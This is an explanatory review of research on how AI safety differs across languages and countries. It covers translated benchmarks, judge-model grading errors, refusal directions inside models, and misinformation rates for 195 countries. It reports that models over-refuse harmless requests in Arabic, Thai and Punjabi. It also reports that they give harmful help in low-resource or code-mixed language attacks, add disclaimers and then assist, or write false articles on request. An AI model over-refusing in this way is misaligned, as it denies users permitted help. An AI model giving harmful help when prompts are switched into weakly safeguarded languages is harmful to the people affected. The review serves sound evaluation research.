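A model that doesn't understand Javanese can't give useful harmful advice in it, which would make it look safe. Zhang and colleagues used another language model to check Grok's answers for this, and it found signs of incomprehension in about 2% of the answers in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali. Leaving those answers out raised the Javanese rate from 15.4% to 16.1%, still six points below the English rate. The researchers also read 300 prompts and answers from reversed configurations and found detailed help in English where the same model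 briefly refused in a low-resource language. Incomprehension therefore explains very little of the reversal, at least for Grok.

Another possible explanation is that MultiJail was written in English, and the original prompts may work better than their translations. Zhang and colleagues reply that the reversal also appeared on XSafety, in 22 of 53 configurations. This is stronger evidence than they suggest, because most XSafety prompts were originally written in Chinese and the English versions are translations. In 2023, all four models that Wang and colleagues tested were safest in English on these prompts, so the change must come largely from the models.

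The direction of the gap depends on the prompts as well as the company. On XSafety, eight of Grok's 16 configurations no longer showed the reversal, while eight of OpenAI's did. Zhang and colleagues have no tested explanation for the reversal. Companies may have aimed for different balances between safety and helpfulness, and a model trained to be very obliging might show this most in the language it handles best.

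The study also found that models were less consistent in low-resource languages. When a model answered the same prompt ten times, it more often gave a mix of safe and harmful answers. The average rate of harmful answers doesn't show this inconsistency. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 10% of the time in both English and Javanese. A test that records one answer per prompt would show no difference between them. But suppose the model always fails on the same tenth of the prompts in English, while in Javanese it fails on each prompt one time in ten. Someone who asks a question ten times then has a 10% chance of seeing a harmful answer in English and a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, chance in Javanese.

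Zhang and colleagues tested how well other languages predict a new one by fitting the formula to nine languages and predicting which answers in the tenth were safe. Given a random pair of one safe and one harmful answer, the formula rated the safe one as more likely to be safe 87.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Adding τ made no difference, so knowing which models are generally safe and which prompts are generally hard was enough. But this measure only tests whether the predictions are in the right order, and it would be just as high if the rate of harmful answers in the new language were double what the formula predicted. The predictions also used nine languages, which provide more information than English alone.

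### How much does translation quality matter?

Bad translations seem to explain little of the gap between languages. If they caused most of it, the gap would be better evidence about the tests than about the models. Zhang and colleagues compared τ with four automatic measures of translation quality and found a correlation of about −0.10. Better translations went with slightly smaller gaps, but translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation. For Chinese, Thai and Bengali, they also had native speakers rate all 945 translated prompts, and the correlation was weaker still, at −0.01.

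Onuoha and colleagues, in their audit of Hausa, Swahili and French data, cite the opposite conclusion, that translation quality is the dominant factor. Both conclusions could be right if they concern different things.

The 1% applies only to τ, which compares prompts within a language after the formula has removed the language's general difficulty. If every Swahili translation were slightly stilted and models handled stilted text less safely, the effect would appear in γ and not in the correlation with τ. A comparison of whole languages or datasets might then show a large effect of translation quality.

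Native speakers rated only 40 of the 945 translations (4%) as poor or unintelligible, so translation quality varied too little to explain much of the variation in τ. The poor ones did have a higher average τ, 0.58 compared with 0.13 for good ones. Six of the most extreme cases were outright mistranslations. One turned a question about starting a car without its key into a question about warming it up.

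A wider range of translation quality is unlikely to reconcile the two conclusions on its own. When a share p of the translations is poor, their contribution to the variance is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.04 when 40 of 945 are poor and 0.25 when half are, about six times as much. By this rough calculation, even in a dataset where half the translations were as bad as the worst ones here, translation quality might explain around 6% of the differences between prompts.

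Comparing separate translations of the same prompts would give clearer evidence. Researchers could translate each prompt into Hausa twice, once carefully and once carelessly, then give both versions to the same models and see whether the careless translations increase harmful answers across all prompts or only for particular ones. Comparisons also need a consistent definition of "harmful answers", since a guard model that reads a mistranslated safety rule may fail for reasons that don't apply to a chatbot refusing a request.

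### How refusal can fail to carry over

The most common explanation for weaker safety outside English is that developers do most of their safety training in English. A model may then learn to refuse harmful requests in English without learning to refuse the same requests in Bengali. Wang and colleagues found some evidence for this in 2023. When they told ChatGPT to think in English before answering in the user's language, unsafe answers outside English fell by 42%. The model could evidently give safe answers in those languages but often didn't.

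*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (June 2026) suggests that targeted training can close such a gap. Shah, Singh and colleagues measured how strongly six open models prefer agreeing with a user's claim to disagreeing with it, in 38 languages. Agreement was 11 to 36 percentage points higher, depending on the model, in five languages almost absent from safety training, including Khmer and Lao, than in high-resource languages. In the middle group, which includes Hindi and Tamil, two models built with such languages in mind showed practically no difference from high-resource languages. Both still did badly in the five neglected languages.

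The penalty was about the same for dangerous topics as for neutral ones. For one model, Qwen2.5, it was 19.8 points on topics such as illegal activities and 18.2 points on neutral topics. If safety training transferred well, the penalty should have been smaller for the dangerous topics.

Shah and colleagues also propose that models could find harmful ideas harder to recognise in languages with little training data because words in those languages are often split into many small pieces, called tokens. Models did agree more in languages whose words were split into more pieces. But the study counted any text between spaces as one word, and Khmer, Lao and Burmese don't put spaces between words, which alone would give them a high number of pieces per word. Languages with little training data also tend to get both poor splitting and poor safety training, so the correlation can't show which one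 causes the problem.

A more specific idea is that a model may represent the meaning of a harmful request in Hausa but still not refuse it. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (August 2026), Oppong, Sahil and colleagues looked for this inside several open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using Hausa, Swahili, Amharic and Twi, a language of Ghana.

A model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers, its hidden state. Oppong and colleagues averaged the hidden states for harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The result is the refusal direction, r(English). Earlier research had found that models tend to refuse when a prompt moves their hidden state along this direction. The team then calculated the same difference for each African language, r(language), and measured how much of it points the same way:

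retained share = [r(English) · r(language)] / [r(English) · r(English)] × 100%

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. A value of 100% means harmful prompts in Hausa push the model towards refusal as far as harmful English prompts do. At 0% they don't push it that way at all, and a negative value means they push it slightly the other way. The table gives the results for directly translated prompts, measured at a middle layer of each model.

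| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |

Only Swahili in Llama retained more than a tenth of the English signal. Having native speakers rewrite the prompts to fit local culture made little difference to the share retained, so cultural content was not the main obstacle.

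Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models encode the harmful concepts but don't connect them to their safety mechanisms. The missing connection is clear, but there is weaker evidence that the models understood the requests. That evidence is mainly a similarity of at least 0.95 between the models' representations of the direct translations and the culturally adapted versions. A model would represent two versions of the same Hausa sentence similarly even if it understood neither. Small models have limited ability in Hausa and Twi, so they may have represented harmful and harmless prompts in much the same way. It would help to repeat the measurement with a distinction unrelated to safety, such as praise versus complaints. If that distinction carried over into Hausa and the refusal direction didn't, the problem would lie in the safety training.

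The study also didn't examine the models' answers, so a model with a low retained share in Hausa could still refuse by some other internal route.

Other evidence suggests that larger models do share one mechanism across better-resourced languages. Oppong and colleagues cite earlier work that found a universal refusal direction. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared four open models of 27 to 72 billion parameters with versions that had a single refusal direction removed. For Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, removing it reduced safety about as much in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai as in English. That would be hard to explain if each language had its own mechanism. These models are larger than those Oppong and colleagues studied, and the languages have more text, so it is unclear which difference matters more for Hausa.

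Some people get help with harmful tasks by asking in a language where safeguards are weaker, so weak safeguards in Hausa can endanger people who don't speak it.

### When the model refuses too much

A model can also have a low unsafe-response rate because it refuses requests it should answer. If the woman in Kano asks in Hausa which medicines are dangerous for a toddler, a refusal could put the child at risk.

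LinguaSafe contains a likely example. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's vulnerability score was 14.0 in English but only 7.0 in Arabic and 5.9 in Thai, which would make it about twice as safe in those languages. But it also treated many harmless Arabic and Thai prompts as dangerous. Ning and colleagues suggest that its training lacked examples in these languages of requests that sound risky but are harmless. The exact scores call for some caution, because Claude's results for the 12 languages average 15.5 while the paper gives an overall average of 12.0, so at least one of its tables must contain an error. The same check works for GPT-4o.

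In IndicSafe, a small Mistral model refused 61.6% of the harmless control prompts in Punjabi and 30.4% in Bengali. It was also one of the two least safe models overall, with 45.5% of its answers labelled unsafe, so its frequent refusals evidently didn't make it safe.

Refusals are only the most visible cost. Yoon and colleagues wanted to know how much less helpful safety training makes a model, and whether speakers of some languages lose more than others. They gave the original models and the versions without a refusal direction the same harmless but sensitive-sounding questions, 300 in each of six languages. GPT-5-mini then chose the more helpful of the two answers. Their measure for a language is

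safety cost = share of questions for which the version without the refusal direction gave the better answer

Comparing two versions of one model largely cancels out its general weakness in a language, since both versions share it.

Most of the other languages had a higher safety cost than English. In most of these cases, the original model's safety mechanism also prevented fewer harmful answers than it did in English. Yoon and colleagues call this combination a double penalty. Qwen3, however, had a low safety cost in some languages, apparently because its safeguards rarely activated there.

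Outright refusals accounted for most of the difference between the two versions only on the hardest questions. On other questions, both usually answered, but the original model's answers tended to be less practical or less complete. For example, someone asking about medicine safety might get a polite, accurate reply that leaves out the dose. A test that counts only refusals would miss such omissions.

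With 300 questions per language, each measured loss in helpfulness has a margin of error of up to about six percentage points, so small differences between languages could be due to chance. None of the languages is African or South Asian. Extending the method to Hausa would be difficult because Yoon and colleagues deliberately chose models that follow instructions well in every language they tested. If both versions of a model write poor Hausa, a judge can't reliably tell which answer is more helpful, so we still wouldn't know how much helpfulness Hausa speakers lose to safety training.

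## What do translated tests miss, and can the answers be graded?

Most comparisons of safety between languages use prompts translated from English and rely on a language model to grade the answers. Either step can distort the result. For example, translation may remove the harmful request from a prompt, and the grading model may miss harmful answers in a language it handles poorly.

### Wording

Even an accurate translation can stop a prompt from testing what it was meant to test. In the joint exercise by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, one prompt about copyright infringement involved T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. Canadian researchers translated the prompt into Cantonese and graded the answers from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. The request was then harmless, because Eliot's work has been out of copyright in Canada since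 2016.

Small inconsistencies matter more in tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes cases where translators changed a name in the instructions but not in the tool the agent had to use, which sometimes made the tool fail. On some harmless tasks, a technical failure counted as a failed safety test, so a translation error could make an agent look less safe.

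Ning and colleagues tried to reduce such errors when they adapted English prompts for LinguaSafe, their test in 12 languages. Their process has four steps:

1. Google Translate or a language model produces a first translation.
2. A language model lists the errors as critical, major or minor, and scores from 0 to 1 how well the text still works as a safety prompt.
3. If the score is too low, a language model rewrites the text to fix the listed errors.
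4. Human annotators review and correct the result.

In samples of 500 prompts, plain translation by a language model had errors in 71% of the Bengali prompts and 36% of the Malay ones. The full process cut these rates to 12% and 3%. The lower rates include the human corrections, so they don't measure what the automatic steps achieved alone.

A prompt with an error can still work, because the process also counts awkward style and foreign date formats as errors. The error rates therefore aren't directly comparable with MultiJail's 4% of poor translations.

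Ning and colleagues' instructions also create a bias, because they let annotators make an adapted prompt more harmful than the English original but never less. This prevents annotators from softening the test, but it may leave the Bengali prompts more harmful on average than the English ones. A model could then do worse in Bengali just because the requests are more harmful.

### Harms that English sets leave out

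Some dangers are missing from translated sets because nobody thought of them in English. Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025), in *IndoSafety*, took five broad risk areas from an English dataset and added a sixth for Indonesia. It covers seven types of harm (the paper's text says eight but describes seven):

- ethnic stereotypes and misrepresented traditions
- one-sided accounts of disputed history
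- false or sensitive claims about Indonesian people and organisations
- misuse of Pancasila, the national ideology
- support for regional separatism
- insults to religions and local beliefs
- supernatural claims presented as fact

The team wrote 321 prompts for these by hand and had a language model, QwQ-32B, write more in the same style. They had considered more capable models, but those models' safety filters blocked the work. After manual checks, the sixth area had 1,042 of the dataset's 2,514 prompts.

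The added prompts can change which model looks safer. The table uses the paper's results for 500 prompts in formal Indonesian and separates the general prompts from the Indonesia-specific ones. SahabatAI is a model built for Indonesia.

| Model | Unsafe on 377 general prompts | Unsafe on 123 Indonesia-specific prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.8% | 10.6% |
| SahabatAI | 9.8% | 25.2% |

A developer with only the general prompts would have thought the two models about equally safe.

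The general prompts were still useful. Azmi and colleagues translated the general misinformation prompts from English and adapted them. All ten models they tested did worse on these than on the Indonesia-specific prompts, a weakness that a good translated set would have found.

Local categories can also reflect local politics, so people in the country may disagree about them. An answer fails the separatism test if it supports any region's separation from Indonesia. A Papuan who favours independence might call that censorship. Several grading questions are about whether publishing an answer could break government policy or law.

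### Formal and everyday language

Azmi and colleagues also prepared versions of the 500 formal prompts in colloquial Indonesian and three regional languages (Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau). They drafted the colloquial version with GPT-4o and the others with Google Translate, and native speakers corrected them all. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers for the six models tested in at least one regional language.

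| Model | Formal | Colloquial | Javanese | Sundanese | Minangkabau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION | 11.0 | 14.0 | 25.0 | 25.8 | – |
| Sailor2 | 40.2 | 32.8 | 39.2 | 35.6 | – |
| SeaLLMs | 7.2 | 9.2 | 14.0 | – | – |
| SahabatAI | 13.6 | 19.8 | 26.6 | 34.8 | – |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 11.6 | 19.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 7.2 | 9.4 | 12.0 | 13.6 | 9.6 |

Mustafa and Wu say models gave unsafe answers at substantially higher rates in both colloquial Indonesian and the regional languages. The published figures support this for several models in the regional languages, but not for colloquial Indonesian. The average unsafe rate across all ten models rose only from 13.9% in formal Indonesian to 15.1% in colloquial Indonesian, and Sailor2 did better in colloquial Indonesian.

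The regional gaps are less certain than they look, because GPT-4o graded every answer and people checked its grades only in formal and colloquial Indonesian, on 100 prompts each. The largest gaps appeared in other languages, where nobody checked the grades.

Safety training in the formal language may also help with the others. Azmi and colleagues trained Sailor2 on formal Indonesian prompts paired with safe answers. Its unsafe answers to the 500 test prompts fell from 201 to 35 in formal Indonesian and from 196 to 45 in Javanese. The true benefit is probably smaller, because the training and test prompts came from the same pool and GPT-4o both wrote the safe answers and graded the results. The dataset doesn't test for over-refusal, so Sailor2 may also have started refusing harmless requests.

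A colloquial version of a formal prompt may still not resemble what people type, especially if they mix languages. Mustafa and Wu describe CSRT, a benchmark in which mixing languages within a sentence made attacks 46.7% more successful than attacks in English alone. Filters meant to catch attacks by blocking statistically unusual text stopped 97.9% of harmless mixed-language queries and 87.1% of harmless Bengali ones. If the woman in Kano wrote in a mixture of English and Hausa, such a filter might block most of her questions.

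### Cultural content or harder prompts?

*FLAMES*, an older Chinese benchmark, looks like strong evidence for locally written tests. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2023) had people write its 2,251 prompts in Chinese, some about traditional values such as harmony and benevolence. They reported that attacks on ChatGPT succeeded 53.09% of the time, compared with 1.63% and 3.1% on two earlier Chinese sets. Mustafa and Wu take the difference as a sign that models can pass simpler tests and still fail when a question requires knowledge of local values.

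The paper points more towards harder prompts. Huang and colleagues asked the writers to disguise harmful intentions, for example by presenting a harmful question as a well-meaning one. They tried the prompts on several models and discarded or rewrote any that broke none of them.

That selection alone can greatly raise the failure rate. Suppose a team drafts 1,000 prompts and screens them on several models, including ChatGPT. ChatGPT fails on 30 prompts, and at least one model fails on 60, including those 30. If the team keeps only those 60, ChatGPT's failure rate rises from 3% to 50% without any change in the model or the subject matter.

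The models also did relatively well on the prompts about Chinese values, which surprised Huang and colleagues. If cultural content had been the main difficulty, the models should have scored among their lowest on those prompts.

The marking was also strict. The 53.09% is the share of answers that weren't completely harmless, averaged over the benchmark's five subject areas. In one example, a user who drank a colleague's milk tea without asking wants to know how to quench their thirst. ChatGPT suggested water and coconut water but lost a mark for not mentioning that taking the drink was wrong, so its answer would count towards the 53.09%.

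The published averages make it possible to work out how many answers got the lowest mark. On fairness, for instance, 45.4% of ChatGPT's answers got the full 3 marks and the average was 2.394. That requires 48.6% with 2 marks and only 6.0% with 1:

3 × 0.454 + 2 × 0.486 + 1 × 0.060 = 2.394

The same calculation for all five areas shows that an average of about 28% of answers received the lowest mark. This includes some answers that merely failed to point out that something was illegal.

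FLAMES therefore shows that careful adversarial writing finds many failures that simple prompts miss, but it does not show that the cultural content caused those failures. To test whether it did, researchers could write each attack twice, once around a Chinese custom and once around an ordinary situation, and use both versions without screening them.

### The case for translation

Translation gives every language the same requests, which makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 50 of 500 prompts in Indonesian (10%) and 70 of 500 in Javanese (14%). If the two sets contain different prompts, the 95% margin of error on the gap is 4.0 points, as large as the gap.

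If the prompts match and 40 of them cause harmful answers in both languages, then 10 fail only in Indonesian and 30 only in Javanese. Only those 40 mismatches add uncertainty to the comparison, and the margin shrinks to

1.96 × √(10 + 30 − 20²/500) / 500 = 0.025

or 2.5 points. A test with unmatched prompts would need about 1,340 per language to be as precise, and even then one set might simply be harder than the other.

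Matching fails if a request means something different in the other language, as with the poem by Eliot. Sometimes matching is impossible. According to Mustafa and Wu, SafetyBench dropped the whole category of sensitive topics because Chinese and English answers to political questions differed systematically.

The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, warns in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that models may also have seen older English tests in training, and that translations of those tests inherit the contamination. If a model has learned the right responses mainly in English, it will look safer in English than it is, and the gap with other languages will look too large.

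Translating prompts is usually cheaper than writing them natively, which can take many institutions, as it did for AfriHate. FLAMES reports its costs more fully than RTP-LX, which gives hourly rates. Huang and colleagues paid about 10 yuan per prompt and 2 yuan per graded answer. Writing 2,251 prompts therefore cost about 22,500 yuan, and grading roughly 22,900 answers cost about 45,800 yuan, for a total of roughly $9,500. Grading cost twice as much as writing because people judged answers from 17 models, and translating the prompts would not have reduced the grading cost.

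Native writers also bring their own biases. Most of AraSafe's contributors are Egyptian, and the remaining third come from seven other countries. *SalamahBench* (2026) reports that only 1,254 of AraSafe's prompts are harmful. If everyone contributed equally, those seven countries would have supplied about 420 of them, an average of 60 each. So few prompts could easily miss a scam or an insult specific to Morocco or Iraq.

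A test can combine translated questions with ones written by native speakers. *Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation* (2024) introduced a set with about 2,700 general questions translated from Chinese through English into Arabic, and about 3,100 questions that 22 native speakers wrote on risks specific to the Arab world. The translated questions allow comparison with other languages, and the new ones cover dangers that the original set missed.

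### How a grading error changes a gap

Tests on this Arabic set seemed to show that models were much less safe in Arabic than in English. But *Jais 2* (2026) reports that the developers of an Arabic model had people check a random sample of answers and found that the judge model had often marked harmless ones as harmful. The developers then changed one of the judge's grading questions. They were evaluating their own model, so a more lenient question also suited them, but the case shows that a gap between the languages can come partly from the grading.

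The effect depends on two kinds of error. If r is the true share of harmful answers, s the share of those that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, then

measured rate = r × s + (1 − r) × f

The table applies this to invented figures for English and Hausa.

| Case | True rate (r) | Harmful answers caught (s) | Harmless answers flagged (f) | Measured rate | Answers graded wrongly |
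|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10% | 90% | 2% | 10.8% | 2.8% |
| Hausa, judge too lenient | 20% | 50% | 2% | 11.6% | 11.6% |
| Hausa, judge too strict | 10% | 90% | 12% | 19.8% | 11.8% |

In the case with the lenient judge, the model is twice as unsafe in Hausa, but the judge rates it almost the same in both languages. In the case with the strict judge, the model is rated nearly twice as unsafe in Hausa even though it is equally safe in both. The two judges make about the same number of mistakes in Hausa, so readers can't tell whether the measured gap is too small or too large if a study reports only how often its judge disagrees with people.

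If people grade a sample in each language, researchers can estimate s and f and correct the result:

r = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

For the lenient judge, this gives (0.116 − 0.02) / (0.50 − 0.02) = 0.20, the true rate.

### The institutes' two exercises

National testing institutes, led by Singapore, have twice compared AI grading with human grading across languages. In the first exercise, they translated over 6,000 prompts and tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. A third model graded the answers, and then people from the institutes graded them.

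The judge disagreed with people most often in Japanese (18.9% of answers) and Telugu (15.0%), followed by Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). In the other four languages, including Swahili, the rate was 5% or less. The amount of text in a language doesn't explain this order, since Japanese has far more than Swahili.

Most often, the model began with a warning and then helped anyway, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning. In one case, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal and ethical issues but also explained what the test would require. The judge accepted the answer, but the human grader thought it encouraged the user.

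The institutes' safety results use the human grades, so these errors don't distort them. Both models were generally slightly less safe outside English, with every language within about 10 to 15 points of the English result. In Japanese, the judge's disagreement with the human graders was larger than any of these gaps. On privacy, though, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

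The second exercise, which Seah and colleagues describe, tested AI agents on fraud and leaks of private information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Two models acted as agents and two others as judges. One judge's verdicts differed from people's on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's on 23% to 41%. These rates were highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

Agents are harder to grade because the judge has to follow a series of actions as well as read the final answer. In one task, the user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classified the request as harmless. In other tasks, the agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. Human graders counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some judges passed it because the agent hadn't finished.

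The judges were usually more lenient than the human graders, but in Mandarin both were stricter. A comparison of Telugu and Mandarin that relies only on these judges could therefore be too lenient for Telugu and too strict for Mandarin.

Harder tasks explain only part of the higher disagreement in the second exercise, which also used different models, risks and procedures. After feedback from the first exercise, the organisers kept the judges' verdicts off the main grading sheet to avoid influencing the human graders. If the judges' verdicts swayed graders in the first exercise, its disagreement figures are too low.

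### Other graders, including people

The same problem affects other automatic graders. *Aya Model* (2024) translated harmless English prompts into 13 other languages and used software to score them for toxicity. Some languages consistently scored higher than others. Translation may have made some prompts more toxic, but differences in how the software scores each language could have produced the same pattern.

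Guard models, which many tests use to grade answers, can work well in one language and fail almost completely in another. Mustafa and Wu cite RabakBench, a test for Singapore, where a guard model called WildGuard had an F1 score of 78.89% on Singlish and 2.32% on Tamil. F1 combines how much harmful text a system catches with how often its warnings are correct. A grader that weak in Tamil would probably label almost all Tamil answers safe.

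Culture can also affect how models phrase refusals. The institutes' graders noticed that models avoided direct refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where a blunt "no" would seem impolite. LinguaSafe uses keywords and a small language model to detect refusals, and either could miss a polite deflection.

Abed, Khan and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS* that judges such as GPT-4o performed poorly compared with human annotators. On FLAMES, GPT-4 gave the same mark as people only 61.3% of the time, even with worked examples and explanations. A smaller model that Huang and colleagues trained on human grades agreed with them 79.5% of the time. Training a judge on local grades can evidently help, but it takes thousands of human-graded answers.

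Human grades aren't a perfect standard either. In the first joint exercise, graders sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again, and most languages had few people to cross-check the work. Each institute graded one to three languages, so the high figure for Japanese might reflect stricter graders as much as a worse judge. The institutes attributed over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers, so differences between graders could account for up to a fifth.

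Annotators don't always agree more in languages with more text. Mustafa and Wu cite HASOC, a series of hate-speech detection competitions, where annotators agreed more in Bodo, a small language of north-east India (a kappa of 0.63), than in English (0.37).

The Frontier Model Forum's brief recommends checking a judge separately in each language and cultural context, and reporting how much human graders disagree. This needn't cost much. *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?* (2023) reports paying graders $14 to $30 an hour, depending on the place. Researchers need around 100 harmful Hausa answers to estimate the share a judge catches to within about 10 percentage points. If a fifth of the model's answers are harmful, a grader has to read 500 to find that many. At 30 answers an hour, that takes about 17 hours and costs between $230 and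 $500, or twice that with a second grader to measure disagreement. If a safer model gives harmful answers only 2% of the time, the grader would have to read 5,000, at ten times the cost.

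## Is the gap about the language people use or the country they live in?

The woman in Kano may write to chatbots only in English, and many people in other lower-HDI countries can write English, French or Arabic, which developers are far more likely to test than Hausa. It is unclear how many of them use those languages with AI, because surveys rarely seem to cover this. If models handle requests about Nigeria less safely than requests about the United States, they may do so in English too, and adding more test languages would not reveal it.

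Invented figures show how easily the two effects get mixed up. Suppose a model gives harmful answers at these rates:

| | Prompts about the United States | Prompts about Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| In English | 5% | 10% |
| In Hausa | 15% | 20% |

A researcher who compares a standard English test with one that Nigerians wrote in Hausa would find a gap of 15 points, from 5% to 20%. Language accounts for ten of those points and country for the other five, but the researcher might attribute them all to language. Translating the American prompts into Hausa would reveal only the ten points due to language, and safety training in Hausa might do nothing for Nigerians who write in English.

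"Country" is also ambiguous. It can mean the country a request is about or the country where the user lives. A model responds to the text it receives, so if people in Kano and Kansas send identical messages and the service adds nothing about who or where they are, the model can't treat them differently. Where a user lives can affect the answer only if something reveals it, such as a dialect, a name or a stored profile, or if people in different countries ask about different things.

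### Lies about 195 countries

Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, held the language fixed and varied the country that a request was about. They asked models to write articles presenting false claims as true. Their dataset, GlobalLies, took four steps to build:

1. Researchers from eight regions, including Nigeria, Pakistan and the United States, collected 50 to 60 claims each that local fact-checkers had found to be false, and turned them into requests for articles.
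2. They translated the resulting 440 requests into eight languages.
3. They replaced the country, city or person in each request with a blank. One request, for example, is for an article about two cases of Marburg virus in an unnamed country.
4. They filled the blanks with names from each of 195 countries.

The misinformation rate is the share of requests for which the model writes the article. Native speakers graded how GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 answered the original requests. GPT-4o was too expensive to run on every country, so the correlations with the HDI come from Llama alone, which gave 669,280 answers. Llama also graded these answers, after matching the human grades about 90% of the time in a trial. All three models are well behind today's.

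In English, Llama wrote the article for 65.6% of requests about the United States and 83.3% of those about Eswatini, the highest rate for any country. The table gives the correlation between a country's HDI and its misinformation rate in each language. The third column shows the fitted line's estimate of how much higher the rate is for a country with an HDI of 0.4 than for one with an HDI of 0.9. The last two columns show average rates for two types of request.

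| Language | Correlation with HDI | Extra misinformation at HDI 0.4 | Requests naming a country | Requests naming a public figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | −0.42 | 5.3 points | 70% | 37% |
| English | −0.35 | 4.1 points | 77% | 41% |
| Turkish | −0.28 | 2.1 points | 90% | 83% |
| Arabic | −0.20 | 1.7 points | 80% | 69% |
| Igbo | −0.15 | 1.3 points | 76% | 62% |
| Nepali | −0.10 | 0.8 points | 81% | 76% |
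| Urdu | −0.05 | 0.6 points | 74% | 68% |
| Farsi | 0.01 | −1.3 points | 62% | 58% |

The first five correlations are statistically significant but modest. In English, the HDI accounts for about 12% of the variation between countries (0.35²). The fitted line predicts a difference of only four points between very poor and rich countries, while the United States and Eswatini are 18 points apart. Most of the variation in Llama's tendency to lie about different countries therefore has little to do with the HDI.

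The Farsi result is probably an error. At least one country has a misinformation rate of exactly zero in Farsi, but no country falls below 55% in any other language. The published slope and correlation also imply that rates vary at least seven times as much between countries in Farsi as in English. If the analysis counted missing results as zeros, that would explain both patterns. The Urdu results show no such signs of error, so the near-zero correlation there is more believable.

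The last two columns of the table suggest one reason for the link with development. In English and French, Llama complied far less often with requests to lie about public figures than with requests to lie about countries, and these are also the two languages with the strongest HDI correlations. Llama may recognise the name of a British politician and refuse, but not recognise the name of one from Eswatini. At most 93 of the 440 requests name a political or other public figure. If those requests accounted for the whole four-point difference in English, the difference among them would be about 19 points, which is quite possible. Khan and colleagues could check this by calculating the HDI correlation separately for each type of request.

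Plausibility may matter too. Marburg virus has caused outbreaks in Africa, so a report of two cases is more plausible in Uganda than in Norway. Two researchers checked 50 of the filled-in requests and agreed that only two could be true, but a false claim can still sound more plausible in one country than in another.

In GlobalLies, the country is always the one the lie is about. The test doesn't consider where the user lives, so the person asking for an article about Nigeria could be in London. That article could harm the woman in Kano even if she never uses AI. The result would also matter to her as a user if she asked for help with a story about her own city, but Khan and colleagues didn't study what people in each country ask.

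Requests about other kinds of harm don't show the same pattern. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models refused to write text attacking a nationality most often for Mexicans and least often for Americans, Canadians or the French, so the poorer country had more protection. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that Gemini with its safety filters refused most often on political figures from the United States and other developed countries, while many other models had no clear pattern. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that refusals hardly differed by country. Models may have learned both to avoid insulting disadvantaged groups and to be careful about famous politicians, which would favour different countries in different tests.

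GlobalLies shows one fairly direct way that scarce online text can weaken safety. Khan and colleagues tested a safeguard that searches the web before writing an article and blocks the article if the search results contradict the claim. It reduced misinformation considerably in every language, but it was most accurate for claims about the United States and did badly in Igbo. It also blocked many true stories that it couldn't confirm. Any safeguard that relies on web searches will probably work less well for places that few people write about.

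### Knowing a society less well

Two other studies link a country's development to how accurately models represent its society, but neither tests safety. A model that misjudges what Nigerians consider rude can still refuse to help a fraudster, and one that recognizes local insults can still write them on request.

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, September 2026) compared estimates from GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. Participants had rated 150 situations, such as arguing at a party, from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). The models estimated the average ratings in each society, mostly from English prompts.

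HDI scores were available for 85 of the societies. The models' errors were smaller in more developed societies, with correlations between −0.52 and −0.77 depending on the model. These are much stronger than the correlations in GlobalLies, but Eriksson and colleagues warn against taking them at face value. Less developed societies also tended to have two other features that went with larger errors:

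- Their norms were further from those of the average society.
- Their average ratings differed less from one situation to another.

The second feature means that the society as a whole made weaker distinctions between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, at least in its survey answers, not that people agreed with each other. Models tend to make strong distinctions, so their errors are automatically larger for such societies. For example, a model might estimate −2 for one situation and 2 for another. If a society's real averages are −1.8 and 1.8, the model is off by 0.2 each time. If they are −0.8 and 0.8, it is off by 1.2, even though it is equally good at identifying which behaviour people there accept.

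When Eriksson and colleagues controlled for both features, most of the link with development disappeared. A small link in the expected direction remained for two models, and the other two showed no clear link. This doesn't rule out an effect of development, because the HDI and the spread of ratings correlate at 0.71 and the analysis can't fully separate their effects. The controls also matter more to researchers than to users, since someone in a poorer country gets the larger error whatever its cause.

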